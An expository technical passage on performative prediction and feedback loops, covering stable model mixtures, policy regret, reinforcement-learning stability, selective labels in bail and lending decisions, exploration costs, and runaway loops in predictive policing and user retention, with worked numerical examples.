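The evidence for a real jump in Wisconsin is weaker than Farina and Perdomo suggest. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students just on either side of the system's risk threshold, who should be nearly alike apart from their label. It estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, which includes zero.

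One possible reason is that the label did not trigger any particular action. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. A cutoff in a score produces a jump in outcomes only if people act on the cutoff and their actions work.

### Several learners and populations with memory

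The same proof covers several learners who share a population. If each has low regret on its own data, choosing one of the T rounds at random and using every learner's model from that round gives a mixture that is stable for all of them, to within the largest average regret. This result holds for any number of learners and any combined feedback strength, whereas the equilibrium conditions for retraining limit that strength.

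All the models have to come from the same round because the learners have been reacting to each other. If each lender drew independently from its own past models, the lenders could end up with a combination that never occurred in any round. Competing lenders have no obvious way to agree on which round to draw from, so for them the theorem is more useful for describing how they performed over the T rounds than for choosing what to deploy next.

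For populations with memory, Farina and Perdomo call a sequence of models stable if its average loss is at most that of the best fixed model on the same data, plus an amount that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. Any no-regret learner produces a stable sequence, however the data depend on past models. The guarantee covers only the sequence that took place, because the same models in a different order may produce different data. If the population had no memory, the learner could stop learning, keep drawing at random from its past models, and expect data like those it has already seen.

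### Stable mixtures from few deployments

Building a mixture of thousands of past models takes thousands of deployments. Farina and Perdomo's follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, gives a faster search in which the learner tracks the set of rival models that could still beat every model deployed so far. The learner deploys a model from the middle of this set and measures the direct gradient on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, the gradient rules out all the rivals on one side of the deployed model. Once the remaining set is small enough, no rival beats all the deployed models by more than a small margin. The minimax theorem then implies that some weighting of the deployed models is nearly stable, and the learner can compute the weights without deploying any more models.

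In the alternating example, this search is bisection. Deploying 0.5 gives an outcome of 1, so only rivals above 0.5 could have done better. Deploying 0.75 gives 0, which leaves only the rivals between 0.5 and 0.75, so the next model is 0.625. The tenth model is about 0.501, and an equal mix of it and 0.5 is stable to within 0.0005. Refitting to all past data takes more than 7,000 rounds to get that close.

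This search needs about d log(1/x) deployments to reach an error of x with d parameters, which is the figure given earlier. The paper also proves that, when x is below 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case. Each deployment has to last long enough to measure the gradient, and the total number of samples grows like d/x², or d/x if the loss is strongly convex.

When ρ is at most 1, the learner can stop randomizing and average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single model that is also nearly stable. This works even at ρ = 1, where the retraining theorem gives no guarantee, as long as the models come from a bounded range.

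However, these guarantees require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters. Suppose the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome z equals the deployed θ. Every mixture then has a loss of 1, but either θ′ = 0 or θ′ = 1 would have had a loss of ¾ or less on the same data, so every mixture falls short of stability by at least ¼. Neural networks usually have losses that are not convex in their parameters, so the guarantees do not directly apply to them.

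### A runaway loop

Farina and Perdomo argue that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. Whether it does depends on what counts as preventing one. Suppose a model predicts θ, which must be between 0 and 10, and the outcome is then 1 + 1.5θ. The prediction is always too low by 1 + 0.5θ, so retraining raises θ until it reaches 10. That model is stable because the outcome is then 16, and no allowed prediction is closer to it. The squared loss rises from 1 at θ = 0 to 36 at θ = 10, so the only stable model is also the worst one allowed.

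Retraining on the latest data moves the model from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and then 10. Refitting to all past data is a partial update of the kind described earlier, with a step of 1/t in round t. The model therefore rises more slowly, but the 29th model is also at 10. The learner's regret per round then goes to zero, while its loss stays at 36.

This loop stops because θ has an upper limit, not because of the learning method. Refitting to all past data, like other partial updates, can correct overreaction but only slows self-reinforcement. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable models can maximise the performative risk, and leave open which conditions on the distribution map would make them optimal.

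### Policy regret

The guarantee doesn't rule out θ = 10 because regret measures each alternative's loss on data that the alternative did not produce. On outcomes of 16, a prediction of 0 has a squared loss of 256. But if the learner had deployed θ = 0, the outcome and the loss would both have been 1.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified this problem in online learning years before the theory of performative prediction. They point out that a learner can keep its regret low by repeatedly choosing an action that makes every alternative look equally bad. They propose policy regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had if it had used the best fixed action from the start and the environment had reacted to that action instead. The table gives both measures per round for the example above.

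| Deployed | Average loss | Best fixed model on the same data | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | θ = 1, loss 0 | 1 | 0 |
| θ = 5 | 12.25 | θ = 8.5, loss 0 | 12.25 | 11.25 |
| θ = 10 | 36 | θ = 10, loss 36 | 0 | 35 |
| 0 and 10, equally often | 18.5 | θ = 8.5, loss 56.25 | −37.75 | 17.5 |

The two measures rank θ = 0 and θ = 10 in opposite orders. The last row also shows that the definition of a stable mixture is loose. Half the outcomes are 1 and half are 16, and no single model fits both well, so the mixture counts as stable. Yet a learner that used only the data from θ = 0 would move to θ = 1.

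The follow-up paper's search produces mixtures that pass a stricter test, in which moving every model in the mixture slightly towards any common target must not lower the average loss on the current data. The mix of 0 and 10 fails because moving towards 10 improves the model at 0. Only θ = 10 passes in this example, even though it is the worst model.

Low policy regret would rule out both, but no learner can guarantee it in general. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the first action determines the loss in every later round. The loss is 1 if that action was y and 0 otherwise. A learner that picks y first with probability p has an expected loss of about pT over T rounds, while always playing any other action would have given a loss of zero. The learner's ordinary regret is still zero, because its choices after the first round don't affect the loss.

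A guarantee is possible if the environment remembers only the last h actions. The learner keeps each action for a batch of more than h rounds and passes the average loss to an ordinary no-regret method, which treats the batch as one round. After the first h rounds of a batch, the environment has forgotten what came before, so the learner sees what the action costs when used permanently. (Delayed retraining waits for the same reason.) With k actions to choose from and losses between 0 and 1, policy regret is at most about

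(h + 1)(7k ln k)^{1/3} T^{2/3}.

For ten models and a memory of two rounds, this guarantee allows an average excess loss of 0.16 per round even after a million rounds. The theorem also does not strictly cover geometric decay, where the influence of old models fades but never reaches zero.

### Why mixtures are not enough in reinforcement learning

In prediction, the learner can score any rival model on the data it already has, but in reinforcement learning a rival policy would take different actions and so reach different states. Mandal therefore distinguishes two kinds of stability for mixtures of policies. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies produced. It is locally stable if no other policy looks better when the possible gain in each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visited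 that state. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change would increase its reward in the current environment.

Local stability needs no assumption about how the environment reacts. In each round and each state, Mandal's learner multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value times the share of time the policy spends in that state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the uniform mixture over T rounds is locally stable to within

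(1/(1 − γ)²) √(S ln A/(2T)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, about 35,000 rounds are enough to get below 1, when total rewards can reach 10. Regularised retraining of policies needs limits on the environment's sensitivity, but this method does not. It also works for any number of agents who share an environment, if each follows the same rule.

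Global stability can be impossible, even for mixtures. Mandal shows this with a survival chain, an example that the AI model Fable 5 generated. In a two-stage version, the learner chooses between actions 1 and 2 twice. In environment A, action 1 is safe and action 2 is fatal, and in environment B the reverse is true. In Mandal's notation, the unsafe action is fatal with probability 2ε, so this is the case ε = ½. A learner that survives both stages earns 1 in every later step, which is worth 0.9²/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 at γ = 0.9. For each policy, the environment becomes whichever of A and B that policy is less likely to survive.

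A policy that chooses action 1 with probability y₁ in the first stage and y₂ in the second survives with probability y₁y₂ in A and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) in B. The smaller of these is never above ¼, so no deployed policy earns more than about 2.03. If one rival policy always chooses action 1 and another always chooses action 2, then in either environment one survives for certain and the other dies, so their earnings average 4.05. Whatever mixture the learner deploys, at least one of these rivals would therefore have averaged 4.05 or more in the environments the mixture produced.

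Every mixture therefore has a global gap of at least 2.03. Mandal's general formula, which covers chains of any length, gives a looser lower bound of about 0.51 here.

The local test misses this gap for the same reason that single-step checks fail in Mandal's two-player game, described earlier. Suppose A and B each occur half the time, and the learner mixes policies that choose almost evenly in both stages. Switching to action 1 in one stage leaves average survival at ¼, but switching in both stages raises it to ½.

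This is consistent with Farina and Perdomo's theorem. A no-regret learner would still produce a globally stable mixture, but no learner can have low regret in this environment.

### A limit on how far transitions can move

Global stability becomes possible, up to a point, if the transition probabilities stay within a fixed range. Suppose that for every state and action, the probabilities of the next states differ from some reference values by at most ω in total, whatever policy the learner deploys. Within that range they can jump, and rewards can react in any way at all. Mandal proves that a version of the same learner, without the weighting by visits, then has a global gap of at most

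(1/(1 − γ)²) √(ln A/(2T)) + γω/(1 − γ)³.

Only the first term goes to zero with more rounds. At γ = 0.9 the second term is 900ω, so if total rewards can reach 10, ω has to be about 0.001 or less to keep that term below a tenth of the maximum.

Mandal describes the floor as unavoidable because of a lower bound of γω/(8(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.9, that is only about 1.1ω, or 800 times smaller than the upper bound. This lower bound also applies only while the learner has limited data, up to about 830,000 trajectories with 20 actions and ω = 0.001. The example behind it contains a single decision that matters, so local and global stability coincide, and a learner with enough data could bring the gap close to zero. The survival chain sets a floor that no amount of data removes, but with two stages and γ = 0.9, Mandal's formula for that floor gives only about 0.5ω². The size of the permanent floor is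 therefore still largely unknown for small ω.

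## What if decisions determine which outcomes are observed?

A no-regret learner needs feedback on its model's performance in every round, but a lender with selective labels sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepted. Similarly, in bail decisions, a court learns whether a defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. Employers see the job performance only of the people they hire, and police discover crimes only where they patrol.

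This makes it hard to tell whether a model would decide better than the people who decide now. For the same reason, it is risky to train a model on the cases those people accepted.

### Comparing a model with judges

Suppose a model would release a defendant whom the judge jailed. No record can show whether the model was right. The opposite disagreement is easier to check, because if the judge released someone the model would have jailed, the court knows whether that person came back. In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues built a method on this asymmetry in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their method, contraction, requires judges who differ in leniency and who receive their cases at random. With invented numbers, it works as follows:

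1. Take the most lenient judge, who releases 900 of 1,000 defendants.
2. Pick a stricter judge for comparison, who releases 800 of 1,000. Of those 800, 70 fail to appear in court.
3. Rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's predicted risk and remove the riskiest 100, which leaves 800.
4. Count how many of these 800 failed to appear. If the answer is 50, the failure rate is 5% of all 1,000 defendants, compared with 7% for the stricter judge.

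Random assignment makes the two judges' defendants alike on average, so the comparison is fair. However, contraction tests the model as an addition to the lenient judge, because the 100 defendants whom that judge jailed stay in jail. Suppose the model on its own would release 40 of those 100 and 760 of the defendants whom the judge released, and that 46 of the 760 failed to appear. Because the outcomes of the other 40 are unknown, the total number of failures could be anything from 46 to 86. The stricter judge had 70, so the data don't show whether the model alone would have fewer failures. Contraction also can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%.

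In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas to 758,027 pretrial release decisions in New York City. They trained a model on released defendants to predict failure to appear in court from the current charge, age and criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In a policy simulation, using predicted risk to decide whom to release cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

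Contraction alone cannot produce these figures, because the simulated policy releases some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to fill in those people's outcomes using the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

### What judges know and the data do not show

Judges also see things that the records leave out, such as whether relatives came to court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the failure rate is 10% for the half with relatives present and 40% for the other half. If the judge releases only the first half, a model trained on the observed outcomes predicts a 10% failure rate for everyone with that record, but the rate would be 25% if the judge released all 100.

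Judges may also care about more than court appearances. A report by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalyzed the New York data using a framework developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for both possibilities. The framework assumes that judges pursue their own goals and predict risk accurately from the recorded facts and others that only they can see. The data can still contradict this assumption.

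For example, suppose 40% of the people a judge releases from group A fail to appear. The judge also jails many people from group B, of whom at most 20% would have failed to appear, judging by the records of more lenient judges. The judge could have had fewer failures by releasing some of these people instead of some from group A. Private information cannot explain this, because the judge had already used it to choose whom to release within each group. The remaining explanations are that the judge misjudged the risk or preferred to release people from group A.

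Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes Rambachan's finding that the decisions of at least 32% of New York judges are inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. If we accept his framework's restrictions on judges' preferences, the finding supports the claim that many judges misjudge risk, but it doesn't show that any particular algorithm would do better.

### What variation between judges can reveal

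A lender or court can put limits on the missing outcomes without guessing them. Suppose two judges receive random samples of defendants with the same recorded features. Each row below gives a share of all the defendants that the judge saw.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60% | 90% |
| Released and failed to appear | 6% | 18% |
| Failure rate if everyone were released | 6% to 46% | 18% to 28% |

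The lower limit assumes that none of the people in jail would have failed to appear, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have. Since both samples come from the same population, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 18% and 28%.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment to a judge as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. They derive the tightest possible bounds and train a classifier to perform well even in the worst case within them.

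Chen, Li and Mao also give a formula for the exact failure rate. With two judges, it divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases, which here is (18 − 6)/(90 − 60) = 40%. This is wrong, because the true rate is at most 28%. The formula measures the failure rate among the extra people whom the more lenient judge releases, and they are riskier than average if judges can spot risk at all. It gives the right answer only if the difference between judges' release rates is unrelated to risk among people with the same record. They call their conditions for exact identification overly strong, and the example shows why bounds may be safer.

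It may be possible to tell which of two algorithms is more accurate even when the bounds on each one's accuracy are wide. If both treat a person the same way, they are both right or both wrong, whatever the missing outcome would have been, so the comparison depends only on the people they treat differently. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the frontier of algorithms that cannot be made more accurate for one of two groups, or fairer, without becoming less accurate for the other group or less fair. It measures accuracy by classification errors and fairness by how similar the groups' acceptance rates are.

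If the data show that an existing yes-or-no algorithm is off the fairness-accuracy frontier, analysts can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They must make the same assumption about those outcomes for the existing algorithm and every alternative. To identify the frontier exactly, they need much stronger assumptions, namely that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features and that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance.

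Newer methods also improve on contraction for evaluating decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes statistically efficient estimators that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and applied to a criminal justice case.

### How a fixed cutoff locks in errors

All of these comparisons work better when decision-makers disagree. If every branch of a bank uses the same model and cutoff, no branch observes outcomes for applicants below the cutoff.

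Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, and a group of similar applicants would repay 85% of the time. The lender makes ten loans to the group, and there is about an 18% chance that seven or fewer are repaid. If that happens, the lender estimates a repayment rate of 70% or less, stops lending to the group, and never gets the data that would correct the estimate. If it had overestimated a group that repays less than 80% of the time, it would have kept lending and discovered its mistake. With a fixed cutoff, the errors that can persist are therefore the ones that count against applicants.

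Standard corrections for missing data don't solve this. They give more weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones, which works only if every kind of case has a reasonable chance of acceptance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when people choose cases by predicting the outcome that is missing. Chen, Li and Mao describe its remedy as filling in a bad outcome where several experts consistently reject a case. This helps if the experts are right, but if they share a mistaken belief, the model is trained on that belief as if it were true.

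Random acceptance provides the missing evidence directly. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) describes a result by Kilbertus and colleagues from the same year. A deterministic policy, such as a cutoff, can leave all later policies worse than they could have been, but a policy that gives everyone some chance of acceptance lets the lender learn the best policy, which Kilbertus and colleagues find by gradient steps.

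For instance, the lender could approve a random 5% of the 1,000 applicants who score below its cutoff. If 42 of these 50 borrowers repay, the lender estimates a repayment rate of 84%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. When it retrains, it counts each of these loans 20 times, so that they represent all 1,000 applicants. One round is not enough to be confident that the group's repayment rate is above the 80% break-even rate, but the lender can repeat the experiment.

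### How much exploration is worth its cost

Kilbertus and colleagues don't count the losses a lender makes while learning. Wei counts them in a simpler setting, where applicants are indistinguishable and repay with an unknown probability. The lender gains 1 − c from a repaid loan, loses c on a default and gets nothing from a rejection, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of c. Gains and losses are discounted by a further factor of γ with each successive applicant.

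Suppose c = 0.8 and the lender thinks the true repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. It expects a rate of 75%, so it expects to lose 0.05 on the next loan. Suppose also that 20 loans would reveal the true rate. At γ = 0.99, the lender expects to lose about 0.9 on these loans. It would then keep lending only if the rate is 90%, which has a 50% chance, so its expected profit from later loans is about 4.1 and the test is worthwhile. At γ = 0.9, the test is not worthwhile, because the expected loss is about 0.44 and the expected profit from later loans is only 0.06.

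In general, let n be the number of outcomes behind the lender's estimate, p, of the repayment rate. (Both may include some imaginary outcomes that represent its initial beliefs.) The value of following the best policy is

V(n, p) = max{0, p − c + γ[p V(n + 1, p⁺) + (1 − p) V(n + 1, p⁻)]},

where p⁺ = (np + 1)/(n + 1) is the new estimate after a repayment and p⁻ = np/(n + 1) the new estimate after a default. The 0 is the value of rejecting everyone. Otherwise, the lender makes the loan, collects p − c on average, and carries the new estimate forward.

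Wei proved that the best policy accepts everyone while p is above a threshold and rejects everyone once it isn't. The threshold starts below c and rises towards it as n grows. So the lender should be lenient at first, when it learns most from each loan, and become stricter later.

This policy needs no randomness, but it can make an error permanent. Once the lender stops lending to a group, its estimate for that group never changes, even if the early results were poor only by chance. For a lender that discounts the future, some of these errors cost less than the loans needed to rule them out.

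The answer changes if the lender maximizes its average reward over an infinite future. Temporary losses don't affect this average, and Wei shows that the lender should always keep its probability of accepting above zero. That probability can be very small, so the result is little help in deciding how many loans a real lender should make.

### Who bears the cost

In these calculations, the lender pays for exploration. Exploration can also harm borrowers, because a default can damage their credit record. If the lender tests a group by making 50 loans and only 60% of borrowers repay, 20 people default who would have avoided it if the lender had rejected them. The 30 who repay benefit, as do later applicants, because the lender assesses them with a more accurate model.

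Wei notes that c can also reflect applicants' gains and losses, though these are harder to measure. The harm of a rejection is even harder to measure because nobody sees what the applicant would have done with the loan, and the model sets this harm to zero. Counting it would justify more exploration, while counting the damage from defaults would justify less.

In bail decisions, a court explores by releasing some defendants it would otherwise have jailed. Those defendants gain their freedom, while other people bear the risk of any crimes the defendants commit. A court therefore can't decide how much to explore based only on what would improve its predictions.

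### Retraining on accepted applicants

So far in this section, people have not reacted to the model. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo study repeated retraining when people do react. The lender sees every applicant's features but learns outcomes only for those whose scores reach a cutoff, so the ordinary retraining theorem does not apply.

The simplest approach is to retrain on accepted applicants and ignore the rest. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this can fail badly, using an example in which nobody reacts to the model and every applicant would repay. A single feature x is 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The lender's score is θx, with θ between 0 and an upper limit B, and it accepts scores of 0 or more. It predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) and uses the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of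 the predicted probability of the actual outcome.

With complete data, the average loss is

0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ)).

Its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) − 0.1, which is at least 0.4 for every allowed θ, so the best model is θ = 0. But if the lender starts at any θ above 0, it accepts only the applicants with x = 1. On their data the loss is just ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so a single retraining takes θ all the way to B. With B = 5:

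| | θ = 0 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted repayment when x = 1 | 50% | 99.3% |
| Predicted repayment when x = −1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Average loss on all applicants | 0.69 | 4.51 |
| Average loss on accepted applicants | 0.69 | 0.007 |

The lender sees a loss close to zero while its model gives 90% of good applicants almost no chance of repaying. Since retraining at θ = 5 gives θ = 5 again, the model also looks stable. The example relies on a very restricted model, which can't give both groups high scores, but it proves that missing outcomes alone can lead retraining to a model as far from the true stable one as the allowed range permits.

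### Planning for the worst case

To limit this error, Valdrighi and colleagues use the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does see. Let α(x) be the true probability that an applicant with features x repays, and suppose the lender knows that it lies between l(x) and u(x). The expected loss on that applicant is

ℓ(x, 0; θ) + α(x)Δ, where Δ = ℓ(x, 1; θ) − ℓ(x, 0; θ).

This is a straight line in α(x), so it is highest at l(x) or u(x). The worst-case loss replaces the higher of the two values with a smooth upper bound:

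ℓ(x, 0; θ) + ln(e^(l(x)Δ) + e^(u(x)Δ)).

In robust retraining, the lender minimizes the ordinary loss on accepted applicants plus the worst-case loss on rejected ones. This objective keeps the strong convexity m of the original loss.

In the two-point example, a lender that knows nothing about the rejected applicants has to set l = 0 and u = 1. Robust retraining then gives θ ≈ 0.105 instead of B. If the lender knew that at least 12% of the rejected applicants would repay, robust retraining would give exactly θ = 0.

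However, a model close to the stable one can make very different decisions. At θ = 0, every score is exactly at the cutoff, so the lender accepts everyone, but at θ = 0.105 it still rejects the 90% of applicants with x = −1.

For the general guarantee, let κ be the largest possible distance between the result of robust retraining and that of retraining with complete data, starting from the same deployed model. If the feedback strength ρ is below 1, complete retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most ρ. Robust retraining adds at most κ each round, so the distance is eventually at most about

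κ/(1 − ρ).

The models may keep moving within this distance, because the worst-case loss need not be smooth in the data.

For logistic loss with a linear score and feature vectors of length at most R, κ is at most R/m times the share of applicants rejected times the average width of the interval from l to u among them. If R = 1, m = 0.1, the rejected share is 40% and the average width is 0.1, then κ is at most 0.4, and the distance is at most 0.8 when ρ = 0.5 and at most 4 when ρ = 0.9. Feedback therefore amplifies the error from missing outcomes, just as it made a learner lag further behind drifting data.

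### Learning from past acceptances

The lender can narrow the intervals if similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose α changes by at most L per unit of distance between two applicants' features. An accepted applicant x′ then limits α(x) for a rejected applicant x to

α(x′) ± L‖x − x′‖.

Suppose L = 0.15 and an accepted applicant with a 55% chance of repaying is 0.3 away from a rejected applicant. The rejected applicant's chance of repaying is then between 50.5% and 59.5%. The lender calculates these limits from every past acceptance and uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Because the set of accepted profiles only grows, the interval for a given profile never widens.

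If the deployed model also changes people's chances of repaying, the limits need an extra allowance for the distance between the old model and the current one. Old records then become less useful as that distance grows.

The lender cannot learn L from accepted applicants alone. If repayment chances changed slowly above the cutoff but dropped sharply below it, the lender's records would not show the drop. The lender needs expert knowledge or some random acceptances. Valdrighi and colleagues tried random acceptances in a case where the true L was 0.15. Their cautious estimate was 0.457 with 200 randomly accepted applicants, 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000. Even with random acceptances, their method assumed a particular shape for α.

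### Simulated lending

They tested robust retraining on a simulated population of 100,000 applicants, with credit scores and repayment rates based on FICO data for Black and white borrowers. After each deployment, an applicant's score changed by

k(α(x) − ½) × (predicted probability of repayment),

so people who were likely to repay gained and the others lost, and the effect was larger for people the model rated highly. The lender accepted anyone with a predicted probability of at least ½. It also paid a penalty for differences in average model score between the two groups. Each simulation ran for 400 rounds, with ten random seeds.

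At k = 50, robust retraining nearly matched the loss of a lender that could see every outcome, and it ended closer to that lender's stable model than any other method tested did. The average interval for rejected applicants quickly narrowed to a width of about 0.1 and ended at 0.08 (from 0.16 to 0.24).

Pooling accepted applicants from the last three rounds gave almost the same results as using only those from the latest round, so more data of the same kind did not help. A doubly robust estimator, which combines predicted outcomes with reweighting, diverged. It requires everyone to have some chance of acceptance, but applicants below a fixed cutoff have none.

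The main runs gave the lender the correct L. The table shows what happened when it used a wrong one.

| L used | Distance from stable model | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% too low | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| Correct (0.15) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 50% too high | 0.282 | 0.336 |

Underestimating L made the intervals narrower, which brought the model closer to the stable one. It also removes the guarantee, since a narrow interval may miss the true value. With the estimate of 0.287 from random acceptances, the distance rose to 0.363, but the risk increased by only 0.001.

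These results are encouraging, but they don't test the distance bound. The bound does not apply when the feedback strength is above 1, and in this simulation it almost certainly is, because k is 50 or more and the only curvature guaranteed in every direction comes from a penalty with a weight of 0.01.

The simulated applicants also responded smoothly to their scores. Real applicants often learn only whether the lender accepted them, so their response could jump at the cutoff, which would violate the distance bound. Accepting applicants at random near the cutoff might help with both problems, because it would reveal outcomes below the cutoff and make the chance of a loan change gradually with the score. Valdrighi and colleagues leave such policies to future work, along with the social harm of deploying worse models to gather data.

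## Which feedback loops reinforce themselves?

A lender that stops lending to a group never collects the repayment records that could correct its mistake. Other systems keep collecting data, but the data increasingly match their predictions. Police find crime where they patrol, services lose the users they serve badly, recommendations may change people's tastes, and models train on text that earlier models generated. Each of these loops can keep reinforcing itself under some conditions and stabilize under others.

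### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled patrols with an urn of colored balls. Suppose a patrol finds an incident with probability 0.15 in one district and 0.10 in another. The urn holds a red ball for every incident on record in the first district and a black ball for every incident in the second. Each day works as follows:

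1. The police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the district of that color.
2. If the patrol finds an incident, they add another ball of the same color.

When patrols split evenly, 60% of new records come from the first district. Once 60% of patrols go there, it produces 69% of new records, and at 69% of patrols it produces 77%. The district's share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so its patrol share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100%, however small the difference between the two crime rates. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the initial records. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely.

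The proof does not establish how long this takes. If the police start with ten records from each district, the first district's share takes about 57,000 patrols to reach 90%, ignoring chance variation. If each record also has a 1% chance of expiring after every patrol, as in Ensign and colleagues' simulations, the same shift takes roughly 600 patrols.

The correction is to discard a larger share of the records from districts the police visit more often. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to the first district and find 135 incidents, while the other 100 go to the second and find 10. The police keep 10% of the first district's records and 90% of the second's, which leaves 13.5 and 9 on average, a 60/40 split. In the urn, the correction is to draw a second ball after each discovery and record the incident only if the colors differ.

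Residents' reports of incidents also weaken the loop, because they come in regardless of where the patrol goes. The table assumes that these reports reflect the true crime rates.

| Records the police use | Long-run share of patrols in the first district |
|---|---|
| Incidents found by patrols | 100% |
| Patrols' and residents' incidents, weighted equally | 65% |
| Incidents found by patrols, corrected for visits | 60% |

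Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime. If the police only wanted to find as many incidents as possible, sending every patrol to the first district would be the best choice, because it finds 15 incidents per 100 patrols while a 60/40 split finds 13. But a department that never visits the second district cannot notice if crime rises there.

Apart from the proof, the evidence comes from simulations. Ensign and colleagues used crime records from Oakland and estimates of local drug use to compare the two districts with the most recorded incidents. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the uncorrected urn model sent nearly all of them there. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system for predicting crime. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right rate, while the corrected version's predictions fluctuated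 around that rate.

The correction removes only the effect of visiting one district more often. If crime is equally common in both districts but officers record 15 incidents per 100 patrols in one and 10 in the other, the corrected split is still 60/40.

### Users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied a service whose users are more likely to leave if it works badly for them. Group k has Nₖ users with an average loss of Rₖ. A share ν(Rₖ) of them stay for the next round and bₖ new users join, so the group's next size is

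Nₖν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

The service retrains each round to minimise the average loss of its current users, which gives larger groups more influence.

Suppose one group's outcome is always −1 and the other's is always 1, and the service makes a single prediction θ for everyone, with squared error as the loss. Both groups gain the same number of new users each round, and a fraction ν(R) = e^(−R) of a group stays when its loss is R. When the groups are equally large, the best prediction is 0, both losses are 1, and 37% of each group stays. This is an unstable equilibrium. If one group is 1% above its equilibrium size and the other is 1% below, the prediction moves by 0.01 towards the larger group's outcome. The larger group's loss falls to about 0.98 and the smaller group's rises to about 1.02. After one round, the imbalance is about 1.1%, and it keeps growing by about 10% per round while it is small.

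Eventually the prediction is close to the larger group's outcome. The other group then has a loss of nearly 4, and only about 2% of its users stay each round. The group never disappears, because new users keep joining, but most of them leave after one try.

For K groups with equal sizes and losses, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unstable if

s > K(1 − ν)/|ν′|.

Here ν′ measures how quickly retention changes with loss, and s measures how strongly retraining shifts loss between groups when their shares change. s is defined as the largest eigenvalue of GH⁻¹Gᵀ, where G lists the gradients of the groups' losses and H is the curvature of the average loss. In the example, s is 4 and the right side is about 3.4. High turnover makes the loop more stable, because a group's size then depends less on how the service treated it before.

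Their correction, distributionally robust optimization, minimises the worst average loss over all populations within a certain distance of the current one. In effect, it gives more weight to users with high losses, without needing to know their group. The service must choose the minimum group share it wants to protect. In the example, this method always predicts 0 as long as neither group falls below that share. Both groups then keep 37% of their users, and any imbalance shrinks to 37% of its size each round. However, the method also gives extra weight to corrupted or mislabeled records, because they have high losses too.

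The evidence from people is partly simulated. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to use autocomplete to copy tweets in either African-American or Standard-American English, then asked whether they would keep using the system. The researchers fed the answers into the retention model. In the simulation, the correction raised retention for African-American English from 0.7 to 0.85 and slightly lowered it for the other group. Since nobody left a real service, the experiment does not show how much retention depends on accuracy in practice.

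A company that monitors only its average loss could miss the problem. In the two-group example, the average loss falls from 1 towards 0 as the well-served group grows. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about overall accuracy, which can improve because a badly served group contributes less and less to it.

### When one group displaces the others

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* leaves out the fixed inflow of new users. A group's share of the population grows if the model is more accurate for it than for others. If the learner never retrains, the group with the highest accuracy takes over, and average accuracy rises although the model has not changed.

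When a learner retrains, a small initial majority can determine which group comes to dominate. Suppose the learner has two models to choose from. One is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, and the other is right for 70% of A and 90% of B. If A makes up 51% of users, the first model has the higher average accuracy, so the learner deploys it and A grows. If B starts with 51%, the learner deploys the second model and B grows instead.

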